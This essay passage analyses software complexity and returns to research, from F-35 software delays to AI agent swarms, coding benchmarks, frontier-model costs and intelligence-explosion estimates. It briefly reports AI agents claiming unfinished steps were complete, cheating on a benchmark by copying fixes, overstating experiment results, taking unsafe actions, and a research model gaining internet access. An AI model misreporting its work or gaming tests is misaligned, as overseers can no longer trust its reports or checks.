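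The older computers, known as TR-2, had similar trouble. *F-35 Lightning II*, an assessment of fiscal year 2025 by the Pentagon's test office (DOT&E), compares the last three versions of the TR-2 software.

| Version | Test versions planned | Test versions needed | Time from first test flight to release | All planned capabilities? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30R06 | 4 | 7 | 13 months | yes |
| 30R07 | 3 | 8 | 13 months | no |
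| 30R08 | 3 | at least 13 | more than 45 months | no |

That year testers filed 17 fault reports on 30R08, many of them about functions that had worked in earlier versions. DOT&E blames inadequate integration testing and regression testing (rerunning old tests after each change). In McNerney and colleagues' model, changing one component can likewise make the components linked to it worse.

The project had other problems besides links in the code. A new processor arrived late because its design was immature, and a new set of sensors was also behind schedule. Most of the development test aircraft had switched to TR-3, which left fewer for testing the older software. The cybersecurity test team lost many of its staff and completed only three of nine planned tests. The Pentagon also changed the contents of Block 4 several times, and paid the manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, hundreds of millions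 of dollars in performance fees while deliveries fell further behind schedule.

Masiello told the Senate in June 2026 that software complexity had outpaced the programme's capacity for integration and testing. He was asking for money to expand that capacity, but the test record supports his claim. He also plans to release software on a fixed timetable instead of waiting for particular capabilities to be ready.

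The upgrade had made some progress by then. Masiello said that 22 of the original Block 4 requirements had reached the fleet and that six more capabilities would follow that summer (Senate Armed Services Committee, *To Receive an Update on the F-35 Aircraft Program*, 2026). A Navy depot had also converted its first older F-35Bs to TR-3 (Satam, *FRCE Delivers First F-35Bs with Technology Refresh-3 Upgrades*, 2026). But the share of F-35s able to perform all their missions fell from 38% in fiscal 2021 to 25% in fiscal 2025, partly because new jets were waiting for software (Marine Corps Times, *Only 1 in 4 F-35s is fully mission capable, GAO finds*, 2026).

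### Causes in the team and causes in the code

Human teams have to hold meetings, train people and take over half-finished work from colleagues who resign. A single programmer who could do the work of a whole team, remembered every line and never left would need to do none of this.

Other costs would remain. A change to the radar software could still break a cockpit display that depends on it. Old code can also contain hidden assumptions, such as how quickly a computer will respond, that cause no trouble until someone replaces the computer. The programmer would still have to find these problems by analysis or testing. And as long as the F-35 fleet uses two generations of computers, the programme has to keep software working on both.

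The two kinds of cause make each other worse. Links between parts of the code slow programmers more when nobody can remember them all, so part of the 50% loss of productivity that Sturtevant found is due to the limits of human memory. Tangled code also seems to drive programmers away, and they take their knowledge of it with them.

As a rough comparison, improving COCOMO's ratings for teamwork and processes from very poor to very good lowers the exponent by about 0.11, while improving its architecture rating over the same range lowers it by about 0.06. For a program that grows 100-fold, the first change cuts the final effort by about 39% and the second by about 23%, compared with leaving those ratings very poor. The architecture rating depends partly on how well the team has dealt with risks, so even the 23% reduction can't be attributed to the code alone.

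## Large software projects written by AI agents

In 2026, groups of AI agents wrote programs of up to a million lines. Their projects don't involve meetings or staff turnover, so they help separate the costs of human teams from the costs of complex code.

### Four large builds

The coding start-up Cursor announced in January that agents had built a web browser in a week without human help (Goldman, 2026, *Cursor used a swarm of AI agents powered by OpenAI*). Its chief executive said the browser "kind of works". Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, which Anthropic published in February, describes a compiler that 16 copies of the model Claude Opus 4.6 wrote from scratch. A compiler translates code into instructions that a processor can run.

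In May Anthropic used agents to translate Bun, a program that runs JavaScript, from the programming language Zig to Rust. OpenAI used agents to write every line of an internal product, and Lopopolo estimates in *Harness engineering* that this took a tenth of the time it would have taken by hand.

The browser's size in the table below comes from Willison's *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*. For the Bun rewrite, the number of agents comes from The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, the cost from Willison (2026), and the duration and new size from *Anthropic RUSTed the BUN*.

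| Build | Date | Agents at once | Time | Cost | Lines of code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor's browser | January 2026 | several hundred | one week | no figure | over 1 million |
| Anthropic's C compiler | February 2026 | 16 | two weeks | just under $20,000 | 100,000 |
| Anthropic's Bun rewrite | May 2026 | 64 | 10 days | about $165,000 | about 1 million |
| OpenAI's internal product | 2026 | no figure | five months | no figure | about 1 million |

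The C compiler can build the core of the Linux operating system for three kinds of processor, and it passes 99% of most compiler test suites. But its programs run less efficiently than those that GCC, a standard free compiler, produces with all optimisations switched off. As the code grew, new features and fixes often broke things that had worked. Carlini added automatic tests to block such changes, but could not remove several of the compiler's limitations, and concluded that the compiler had nearly reached the limits of the model's abilities.

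Those limits had risen quickly from one model to the next. Earlier Opus 4 models could barely produce a working compiler, and Opus 4.5 produced one that passed large test suites but could not compile any large real-world project. The project size at which progress stalls therefore depends on the model as well as the code.

The browser did not stall in the same way. Lin reports in *Towards self-driving codebases* that the error rate stayed small and steady. The program's structure did cause trouble. An early version had a design that could not grow into a full browser, which Lin blames on the original instructions. In a later run, the agents split the program into many self-contained parts. This left it badly broken, but they had it working again within a few days. They then got several times as much done because they spent far less time waiting for the code to compile. Cursor never meant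 the browser for outside use, so nobody found out how much work was needed to make it reliable.

Agents are clearly much cheaper than people for this kind of work. People need about 39 person-years to write 100,000 lines, according to COCOMO's formula for an average project. At $200,000 per person-year, that is nearly $8 million, about 400 times what the compiler cost. This comparison overstates the saving because the compiler isn't a finished product, but even a tenth of that saving would be very large.

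A fixed saving does not change the returns to research (r), though. Those returns depend on whether cost rises less steeply with size when agents write the code. The Bun rewrite cost about eight times as much as the compiler. It was 5.4 times as large if we count the original Zig code, which gives an exponent of 1.26, or ten times as large if we count the new Rust code, which gives 0.91. Estimates for human teams cover almost the same range, and the two jobs are very different, so we can't tell from them whether agents have changed the exponent.

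### Projects that adopted Cursor

*Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) provides better evidence on whether complexity slows AI-assisted work. It studies 806 open-source projects whose programmers started using Cursor's coding tool between January 2024 and March 2025, dating each adoption by the first appearance of a Cursor settings file in the project's records. It compares changes in these projects with changes in 1,380 projects that had not adopted Cursor but had similar activity and numbers of contributors over the previous six months.

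In the first month, adopters added three to five times as many lines of code as they otherwise would have. Commits (saved sets of changes) rose 55% in the first month and 15% in the second. After that, neither measure showed a significant gain.

Warnings from automatic code checkers rose 30% and code complexity rose 42%, and both increases lasted. Code size accounts for most of the variation in complexity, but adopters' code was still about 9% more complex than that of projects with similar growth.

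He and colleagues also estimated how complexity affects later speed. They write that doubling complexity cuts the number of lines added the following month by 64.5%, but this appears to be an arithmetic error. Their coefficient of −0.718 means that doubling complexity divides output by 1.645, a fall of 39%. The 42% rise in complexity would therefore reduce output by about 22%.

That complexity penalty is real but too small to explain why the gain disappeared. By the same estimates, complexity would have to more than quadruple to cancel the direct effect of using Cursor. He et al. think many developers probably became frustrated and stopped using the tool. Output did stay higher in months when developers were still updating their Cursor settings.

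The study also has limits for our purposes. Lines of code are a poor measure of progress, since a good change can make a program shorter. The models that Cursor used in 2024 and early 2025 were also much weaker than today's, and people supervised them closely.

### Agents that extend their own code

*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) makes agents extend their own earlier code, whereas most coding tests give an agent one task on code that somebody else wrote. It has 36 problems, each with three to eight stages called checkpoints. In one problem, the agent first writes a tool that searches Python code, and later has to add other languages. An agent that writes every part of the tool to work only with Python will have to rewrite much of it.

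An agent passes a checkpoint only if its program passes all the hidden tests, including those from earlier checkpoints. Orlanski and colleagues also measure two kinds of bad code. Erosion is the share of the program's complexity in functions with more than ten independent paths through them. Verbosity is the share of lines that are duplicated or needlessly wordy.

None of the 15 models in the original study solved a whole problem. The average checkpoint cost 2.2 times as much at the end of a problem as at the start. Erosion rose in 77% of runs, compared with 53% of the 473 human-written projects the researchers examined.

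The table below compares the best model in the study with newer models on Snorkel AI's *SlopCode Bench* leaderboard as of November 2026. The leaderboard did not yet include Anthropic's Fable 5.2 or OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra.

| Code written by | Checkpoints passed | Erosion | Verbosity | Cost per checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 14.8% | 0.49 | 0.32 | $1.51 |
| GPT-6 Astra, extra-high effort | 16.3% | 0.56 | 0.16 | $3.87 |
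| Claude Opus 5.5, medium effort | 14.3% | 0.70 | 0.35 | $0.99 |
| Claude Fable 5.1, extra-high effort | 13.3% | 0.47 | 0.24 | $7.91 |
| People (average of 473 projects) | | 0.34 | 0.19 | |

GPT-6 Astra passes 32 of the 196 checkpoints, only three more than GPT-5.5. Its code is less verbose than that of the average human project, but much more of the complexity is concentrated in oversized functions.

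One of the study's experiments suggests that messy code does not cause the failures. When the researchers told GPT-5.5 to avoid common kinds of bad code, its erosion fell from 0.49 to 0.21, well below the human average, but the share of checkpoints it passed also fell, from 14.8% to 9.2%. Much of the difficulty may come from working out what the hidden tests require, since the agents see only a description and some examples. A single early mistake can also make an agent fail every later checkpoint.

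*Multi-step SWE* (Zeng, Liu and Lin, 2026) introduced a harder test in November. It has 69 tasks of 5 to 15 steps each, and an agent gets two to four hours per step. One task is to write an interpreter for the programming language Lua and then update it through four later versions of the language.

| Model | Steps passed | Runs that passed every step |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 56.8% | 18.5% |
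| Claude Fable 5.1 | 49.1% | 17.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 36.7% | 6.9% |

Across all nine models, agents passed 70% of the steps that followed a success but only 14% of those that followed a failure. Early mistakes probably cause part of this gap, because most steps retest old functions. But agents also fail repeatedly on tasks that are too hard for them. If Opus 5.5 had an independent 56.8% chance of passing each step, it would complete an eight-step task only about 1% of the time, so its failures must cluster in certain tasks.

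The pass rate for individual steps fell from 41% in the first fifth of a task to 28% in the last fifth. A complexity penalty would explain this drop, but later steps may also be harder in themselves. To separate the two explanations, Zeng and colleagues plan to give agents a correct version of the earlier code and see how they do on later steps.

### How agents divide the work

Carlini's agents claimed tasks by writing small text files, so that no two agents would work on the same task. This worked well while the compiler was failing hundreds of separate tests, because each agent could work on a different failure. When the agents began to compile Linux, they all ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote one another's changes, so sixteen agents were no more useful than one.

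Carlini solved this by compiling most of the Linux files with GCC and only a random selection with the new compiler. If Linux then failed to run, the new compiler had made an error in that selection, so each agent could look for errors in different files. But this required a compiler that could already compile Linux. Researchers trying to build an AI system better than any existing one have no such reference to compare it with.

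Cursor had similar trouble when Lin first let agents of equal rank coordinate through a shared file, which only one agent could change at a time. Some agents failed to release the file, and 20 agents got only as much done as one to three would have. In the standard equation for research, that implies a λ (duplication) between 0 and 0.37. The agents also avoided difficult tasks and made small, safe changes instead.

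The final system was a hierarchy in which a planner divided the project among subplanners, which assigned tasks to workers. Each worker had its own copy of the code and reported only to the planner that assigned its task. A hundred workers would therefore need 100 lines of communication, instead of the 4,950 needed if every pair of workers communicated.

Checking changes was the next bottleneck. Lin had assigned one agent to inspect and merge all the changes, but it could not keep up with hundreds of workers. Every change also had to be free of errors, so whenever an agent made a small mistake, many others rushed to fix it and the whole system stopped. Lin removed the inspector and let the agents leave some errors for later. The system then reached about 1,000 commits an hour.

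Lin says the amount of text the agents produce now grows in proportion to their number. That would mean a λ of 1 if all the text were equally useful, but some of it is duplicated work that the system deliberately tolerates. Better organisation can still bring large savings. *Agent swarms and the new model economics* (Lin, July 2026) reports that a newer system built the database program SQLite from scratch to a similar standard as the old one, at a fraction of the cost.

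Agents also share the human problem of training newcomers. Each of the compiler project's nearly 2,000 sessions started with no memory of earlier ones, so agents spent a lot of time finding out what others had done. Carlini had them keep detailed notes for their successors. *Persistent Recursive Worlds Enable Autonomous Software Evolution* (2026) describes a more formal version, which stores instructions for later agents in the project's folders and has kept work going for more than a thousand sessions.

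Agents also have trouble collecting information from colleagues. *Top AI Coding Agents Pass the Tests but Finish Fewer Than 8%* (Faisal, 2026) describes a benchmark that puts agents in a simulated software company where 26 colleagues each know part of what a customer wants. Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra passed about 63% of the tests that check whether a change works, but fully completed fewer than 8% of their assignments. A research organisation made up entirely of agents might avoid much of this problem by writing everything down in one place.

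Coordination matters less when a computer can check each answer, as it can with a formal mathematical proof. Many agents can then work separately on the same problem without anyone reviewing every attempt. Failed attempts do no harm, because only one has to succeed. But in a large program, one agent's bad change can break the other agents' work.

### Defects and review

Agents are often wrong about whether they have finished. In Zeng and colleagues' test, 57% of the steps that agents reported as complete, with no mention of problems, failed. Opus 5.5 had the lowest failure rate, at 26%. Few agents ran out of time. They usually stopped once their own tests passed, but, as in chip design, such tests can repeat the agent's mistakes. In successful runs, agents more often checked the program against something independent, such as an established test suite.

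Code that works may still not be good enough to keep. The test Senior SWE-Bench scores agents on whether their code works and whether it also meets an experienced engineer's standards. In July 2026, GPT-5.5 scored 56.8% on the first measure and 15.9% on the second, according to *Claude Fable 5 takes top spot on Senior SWE-Bench* (Ehrenberg, 2026). Fable 5 led on the second measure with 29.1%. Snorkel AI's *agentic Coding LEADERBOARDS* later put Opus 5.5 at 39.3% and Fable 5 at 34.7%. Part of the rise came from Snorkel removing five tasks on which agents had cheated, for example by copying the fix from a newer release.

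AI companies have described how they review agents' code but published few measurements of defects or review time. InfoQ's *Lessons from Building a $100M Product in Six Weeks at OpenAI* (2026) reports on a November talk by OpenAI's Brian Yang about ChatGPT's advertising product. People wrote none of the product's code. The team used several layers of tests and reviewed changes in batches. Yang said the problems included sloppy code and unsafe actions by agents.

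ZenML's *Extreme Harness Engineering* (2026) reports that each engineer on OpenAI's million-line internal product was responsible for 5 to 10 sets of changes a day, and that agents reviewed them. At half an hour per set, human review would have taken each engineer up to five hours a day. Handing review to agents removes that bottleneck, but without defect rates we can't tell how many more faults get through.

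Other companies have had worse results. Agentic AI Foundation's *Dex Horthy* reported in September 2026 that the start-up HumanLayer had let agents work on its code unattended, but the experiment failed because the code deteriorated.

### Rewriting instead of repairing

If agents can write a million lines in days, tangled code may not matter much. A company could let its code get worse for a while and then have agents rewrite it. Suppose a new feature costs $1,000 in clean code and $2,200 in tangled code, the same proportional increase as in SlopCodeBench. A $20,000 rewrite would then pay for itself after 17 features, provided the new code stayed clean that long.

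The Bun rewrite is the best evidence that this can work. Agents translated 535,496 lines in about two days, and each commit went through two reviews. At first nothing compiled, but the agents fixed about 1,600 errors in roughly 12 hours. They then spent several days on further checks, including removing code that bypasses Rust's safety rules. Anthropic has used the new version in its coding tool, Claude Code, since June 2026. Willison quotes its developer's report that the tool started 10% faster on Linux and that otherwise "barely anyone noticed".

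Bun was unusually well suited to a rewrite. Its test suite had a million checks that worked whatever language the program was written in, and the old program showed what each part of the new one should do. When something went wrong, the engineer in charge changed the agents' instructions instead of correcting the code by hand.

Redesigning a program is harder than translating it. Every's *Senior Engineer Benchmark* (2026) tested a redesign in June, using a document editor that was written largely by AI and kept crashing. Several parts of the program could each change what counted as the current document, so the redesign had to replace them with a single, consistent system.

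| Who did the rewrite | Score out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Two senior engineers | 89 and 96 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 91 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 63 |
| GPT-5.5, following Opus 4.7's plan | 62.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 33.5 |

Fable 5's score is impressive, but the benchmark covers only one program, with one run per model and different follow-up instructions for each. The models often identified the right design early but lost points for dropping protections that people had added after earlier failures. Rewriting old code can easily discard what people learned from such failures, especially if nobody has turned those lessons into tests.

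Zeng and colleagues' results also show that agents do not yet update large systems reliably. Thirteen of their tasks involve moving an old program to newer software step by step without changing its behaviour. The best models completed only 19% of their runs on these tasks. Unlike Bun's developer, the agents could not see most of the tests that would decide whether they had succeeded.

Where good tests exist, cheap rewriting could therefore remove much of the cost of accumulated messy code, but it can't remove the dependencies between parts that a program needs to work. A browser's text layout depends on its fonts and images however often agents rewrite the code, and a rewrite that improves one part can still break another. Agents would have to find such faults after each rewrite, so the cost of rewriting will also rise as programs become more complex.

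## Frontier AI models: development costs and measured returns to research

Spending on frontier AI models, the most capable at any given time, has grown much faster than the cost of fighters or chip factories. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Anthropic spent $433 million on computing and infrastructure in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Anthropic's computing budget is quadrupling every year, and OpenAI's is tripling. Staff numbers have grown more slowly. Tadepalli cites an estimate that AI companies have increased their headcount about 2.4-fold a year since ChatGPT came out in late 2022.

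| | Growth per year | Time to double |
|---|---|---|
| Price of a fighter, after inflation | 6.6% | 11 years |
| Cost of a chip factory, after inflation | 13% | 6 years |
| Staff at AI companies | 140% | 9.5 months |
| OpenAI's spending on computing | 200% | 7.5 months |
| Anthropic's spending on computing | 300% | 6 months |

The AI figures are company budgets, which probably include the computing used to serve customers, so they don't strictly measure cost escalation. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) provided a closer measure. It estimated that the cost of training the largest models had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016.

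Rising budgets do not by themselves show that progress is getting harder, because companies also spend more when they expect research to pay off.

### What the money bought

In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026), Epoch AI estimates that the cost of running a model that reaches a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year on average. The cost of scoring 75% on a PhD-level science test fell from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents less than 18 months later. That is a 750-fold fall, compared with about 47-fold over 18 months at the average rate, so the rate differs widely between tests.

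Earlier estimates varied just as widely. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) cites one study that found falls of 10-fold to 1,000-fold a year, depending on the level of performance. Another found falls of 24.5-fold and 3.2-fold a year on two sets of maths problems.

Better software accounts for only part of this, because chips have improved too. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while its raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Gundlach and colleagues tried to isolate the effect of software by tracking the price of reaching a fixed score on a science test with openly available models, then removing the effect of cheaper hardware. According to Tadepalli, the adjusted price fell 3.2-fold a year, with a 90% range of 1.5-fold to 6.8-fold.

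The best models have also improved faster. The top score on Epoch AI's capabilities index, which combines many benchmarks, rose almost twice as fast in the two years after April 2024 as in the two years before. The change roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. Epoch AI looked for the same acceleration in four measures and found it in all but one, which was based on a coding test that allows models only five attempts and no outside tools. Developers have not trained models as heavily for those conditions.

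Fighter aircraft got better, but buyers got hardly any more performance per dollar. AI has so far improved in both ways, since the best models kept getting better and earlier levels of ability became much cheaper. But developers' budgets tripled or quadrupled every year, so the gains could still be a poor return on that spending.

### Is development getting harder?

In November 2026 OpenAI published data in which progress speeds up. If ideas were running out, we would expect progress to slow unless research effort grew fast enough to compensate.

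Developers train a model in two main stages. In pretraining it learns to predict text, and in reinforcement learning it gets rewards for doing tasks well. Pretraining loss measures how badly the model predicts text it has not seen, so a lower loss is better. OpenAI reported the loss of 13 models it had trained since GPT-3.5, measured on a fixed sample of its own code.

Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to these data for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. Loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. Standard scaling laws, which relate loss to the computing and data used in training, would suggest a slowdown instead.

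OpenAI may have made quick gains for a fairly ordinary reason, by applying computing power that it had not yet used for pretraining. The LessWrong user gw (2026) points out in *gw's Shortform* that the company had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. Its president, Greg Brockman, described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. Mowshowitz (2026) similarly notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later.

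On this account, part of the recent fall is catch-up. The two lines give an average fall of about 0.045 a year over the whole period since 2022, which is only twice the earlier rate.

The measurements may also be unreliable. OpenAI concedes that its code sample is small, and Mowshowitz reports that Toby Ord suspects the curve's shape is an artefact. Between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, OpenAI also changed how its models split text into tokens, which can shift the scores.

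Loss also does not capture the effects of training done after pretraining. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3 had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), by Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's loss curve in December. That curve also falls over time, and Kaplan also warns that loss does not capture the effects of reinforcement learning.

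The data are reasonable evidence that researchers had not run out of good ideas for pretraining by 2026. To estimate the returns to research from these data, we would also need to know how much research went into each model.

In *Pre-Training GPT-4.5*, a discussion released in April 2025, OpenAI's Alex Paino estimated that five to ten people could by then retrain GPT-4, which had been the best model in the world two years earlier. This also suggests that methods improve quickly. However, rebuilding a known design with better tools is closer to moving along a learning curve than to doing research, and people still have to find out what works for the next model.

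### Delays for safety

Developers also have to check that a new model is safe, and in 2026 this began to delay OpenAI's work noticeably. In August the company announced a two-week pause of some reinforcement learning, according to Axios. *Managing frontier AI risk* (OpenAI, November 2026) reports that the company also stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access. The two pauses lasted about 25 days in total, or 7% of a year, though the August pause affected only part of OpenAI's training.

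OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters reported that the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November, so the public may have waited only a month longer for a better model, or no longer at all if GPT-6.2 was already due then. Shelving a model resembles a respin in chip design, because the developer learns from a late test that a nearly finished product isn't good enough.

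OpenAI's new rules require staff to make a safety case, an evidence-based argument that a model is safe. Staff must also review each model before it moves from research to internal use, and again before release. OpenAI says its stricter requirements are slowing releases.

A delay of fixed length lengthens each turn of the research loop but leaves r unchanged. Delays would matter much more if they grew with each generation. Kaplan describes a proposal by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, that could have this effect. Companies would agree on limits based on loss and other measurements, and none would cross a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. The pace of development would then depend on the speed of safety research. Lorica reports Anthropic's concern that a limit on pretraining alone would push companies to get more out of reinforcement learning, which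 has its own alignment problems.

### How much AI adds to research now

Chan and colleagues put the automated share of Anthropic's research and development at 26%, based on an unusually detailed count by the company. Anthropic divided the work into 378 kinds of task, weighted each by the staff time it took, and rated how far AI had automated it.

The share of research tasks done by AI does not directly measure how much AI speeds up research. If AI did 26% of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old pace, research would go about 35% faster. The effect could be larger, because AI also helps with tasks that people still lead.

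*Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) tried to measure how much AI assistance speeds up AI progress. METR's researchers spent 11 weeks on internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. They estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), they were confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain this, and they tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance.

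The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on the method used to analyse the benchmarks. It falls to 1.4 if the analysis includes other companies' models. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the reasons for the 80%.

If progress really has doubled, AI must have made researchers far more than twice as productive. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues as follows:

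1. A model's ability depends on training compute as well as software. For ability to grow twice as fast because of software alone, software has to improve perhaps two to three times as fast.
2. Software progress depends on both labour and computing for experiments. If the two matter equally, the effect of extra labour follows a square root, so labour has to become about four to nine times as productive.
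3. Faster progress uses up the easier ideas sooner. After several months of it, researchers may need to be ten times as productive.

Step 3 reflects idea difficulty (β), because the help from AI has to keep growing just to hold the new pace. Anthropic's staff informally report that AI makes them about 12 times as productive, which is close to Cotra's figure. But in May METR reviewed an earlier Anthropic staff survey and found the results weak because the sample was small, the questions were coarse and people have difficulty judging their own speed-up. Anthropic also says its contributors add eight times as much code a day as before AI. In METR's *Notes*, Thomas Kwa infers from this only that coding agents have made individual researchers more than twice as productive.

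AI assistance may not be the main cause of the acceleration. The blogger nostalgebraist notes in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that OpenAI's models began to improve twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced large-scale reasoning training. Nobody credited coding agents then, because they were still weak. Anthropic's models made a similar jump in late 2025, so METR may have measured the same one-off gain at a second company. METR agrees that other factors mattered more in late 2025, but thinks AI has since become the main cause.

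*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR also found no diminishing returns strong enough to stop progress from accelerating further. This finding would be very relevant to r, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, October 2026) tested research skill directly by having Claude Opus 5.5 choose experiments and draw conclusions on eight open-ended AI research tasks, while a fixed coding agent ran the experiments. Opus 5.5 used experimental compute 2.3 times as efficiently as the best of 24 human experts on each task. That efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025.

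TasteVal provides some of the first evidence on whether the judgement of AI researchers can improve fast enough to offset harder problems. In McNerney and colleagues' model with three linked components, judgement must improve fourfold each time software efficiency doubles. Tadepalli estimates that efficiency doubles about every nine months, and at TasteVal's rate judgement would improve eightfold in that time. That would be more than enough, but the trend covers less than a year and only eight tasks. Developers also rapidly increased their spending on computing and staff over that period, so the improvement did not come from AI research alone.

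Epoch AI's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* found much less impressive results when it tested whether two models could invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and both overstated their results. Two newer models did better, but they already knew of the method and still did not fully solve the task. Current models may be good at choosing experiments within a well-defined problem but much worse at coming up with a new approach.

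### Estimates of r

Researchers estimate r by comparing how fast a technology improved with how fast research effort grew. The survey *Estimating Idea Production*, by Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, examines computer chess, where progress is easy to measure. Ho and Whitfill studied three subfields of AI and measured effort by the number of people who published papers in each. Davidson and Houlden used data from computer vision, the branch of AI that deals with images.

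| Estimate | Field | Central r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho | computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |
| Davidson and Houlden | computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill | computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | a third subfield | about 1.2 | 0.38 to 2.71 |
| Ho and Whitfill | language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
| Tadepalli | efficiency of running AI | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |

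Most of the central estimates are above 1, but only the range for language models lies entirely above 1. The estimates are also less independent than they look, since several rely on similar data.

Chan and colleagues use Ho and Whitfill's averages to estimate how fast progress might accelerate after full automation. They take λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, and assume the first doubling of software efficiency takes 4.5 months. On these assumptions, each later doubling takes 76% as long as the one before, and progress becomes ten times faster within about a year and a half.

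A λ of 1.40 is hard to believe. It means that twice as many researchers make progress 2.6 times as fast, as though they never duplicated one another's work. The data mainly determine the ratio of λ to β, so a more plausible λ of 1 would imply a β of about 0.72 and leave r at 1.39. But the acceleration would be slower, with each doubling taking 82% as long as the last and the tenfold speed-up taking nearly two years.

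Chan and colleagues also list reasons why the true r could be higher or lower than these estimates:

- Research and computing grew together, so the estimates may credit researchers with gains that depended on larger training runs. With hardware fixed, r would be lower.
- Most estimates leave out improvements made after pretraining, which would raise r.
- A better model may be worth more than extra copies of a weaker one, which would also raise the returns.
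- The number of published authors may grow faster or slower than the true research effort.

### Tadepalli's two conditions

Tadepalli starts from a problem with the standard equation, which assumes that enough weak researchers can replace one brilliant researcher. This implies that some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models.

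The model therefore separates two kinds of progress. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all. Efficiency is how much research AI does on those tasks with a given amount of computing. A software intelligence explosion needs both to improve fast enough:

- If only efficiency improves, AI does its own tasks ever more cheaply, but people still have to do the rest. Their share of the work shrinks too slowly, so they hold everything up.
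- If only capability improves, AI can do more kinds of task, but the same chips have to cover all of them. The number of AI researchers doesn't grow.

Each of the two conditions has its own r, and both values must be above 1. For efficiency, Tadepalli divides the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research staff. Efficiency doubles about 1.33 times a year and staff about 1.24 times, so the efficiency return is 1.07. Each doubling of research effort therefore makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient, just above the factor of 2 that corresponds to a return of 1.

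The figure for efficiency growth pools four estimates that disagree badly. The table below shows the return that each would give on its own.

| Measure of efficiency | Improvement per year | Implied return |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of running open models, without hardware gains | 3.2-fold | 1.36 |
| Computing to pretrain a language model | 2.7-fold | 1.15 |
| Computing to train an image classifier | 2.5-fold | 1.07 |
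| Language-model gains that don't depend on scale | 1.09-fold | 0.10 |

If we used Epoch AI's 13-fold fall in costs instead, the return would be about 3, but that figure includes cheaper hardware.

The very low estimate in the last row comes from a second study by Gundlach and colleagues, who retrained old model designs with and without later innovations. They accounted for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. Changes that help more as training runs get larger contributed a factor of 2,700, leaving only about 2.6 for all other changes. In an intelligence explosion on fixed hardware, training runs could not be relied on to keep growing, so past gains may greatly overstate what research alone could achieve.

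For capability, Tadepalli uses METR's time horizon, the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model completes half the time. The formula is

capability return = k × s × g_h / ((1 − σ) × g_R)

The symbols have these values and meanings:

- g_h = 1.93 is the yearly growth rate of the time horizon, which has doubled every 131 days since 2023.
- s = 0.46 is the share of that growth due to better software.
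- k = 1.31 describes how research work divides between short and long tasks. At this value, each doubling of the time horizon automates about 60% of the work that only people could do before.
- σ = 0.61 measures how easily progress on some tasks makes up for a lack of progress on others.
- g_R = 0.86 is the yearly growth rate of research staff.

The result is 3.45, with a 95% range of 0.60 to 8.22. Each doubling of research effort cuts the share of tasks that only people can do by a factor of about 2.5. Capability therefore seems to be improving fast enough, while efficiency is close to the threshold.

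Tadepalli then ran 200,000 simulations that drew each input at random from its plausible range.

| Conditions met | Share of simulations |
|---|---|
| Both, so an explosion occurs | 49% |
| Capability only | 37% |
| Efficiency only | 7% |
| Neither | 7% |

Tadepalli warns that 49% is not the probability of an explosion, because it depends on ranges chosen to cover the published evidence. The simulations are more useful for showing which inputs most affect the outcome. No simulation produced an explosion when efficiency growth was in its slowest fifth, but 85% did when it was in its fastest fifth. Learning the true rate of efficiency growth would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, more than learning all the other inputs together.

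The calculation has several weaknesses. The staff figures mostly cover the period since late 2022, but the main efficiency figure covers April 2024 to November 2025. AI never takes over all research tasks in the model, so the model can't describe full automation. The model also counts better-than-human judgement only as an efficiency gain.

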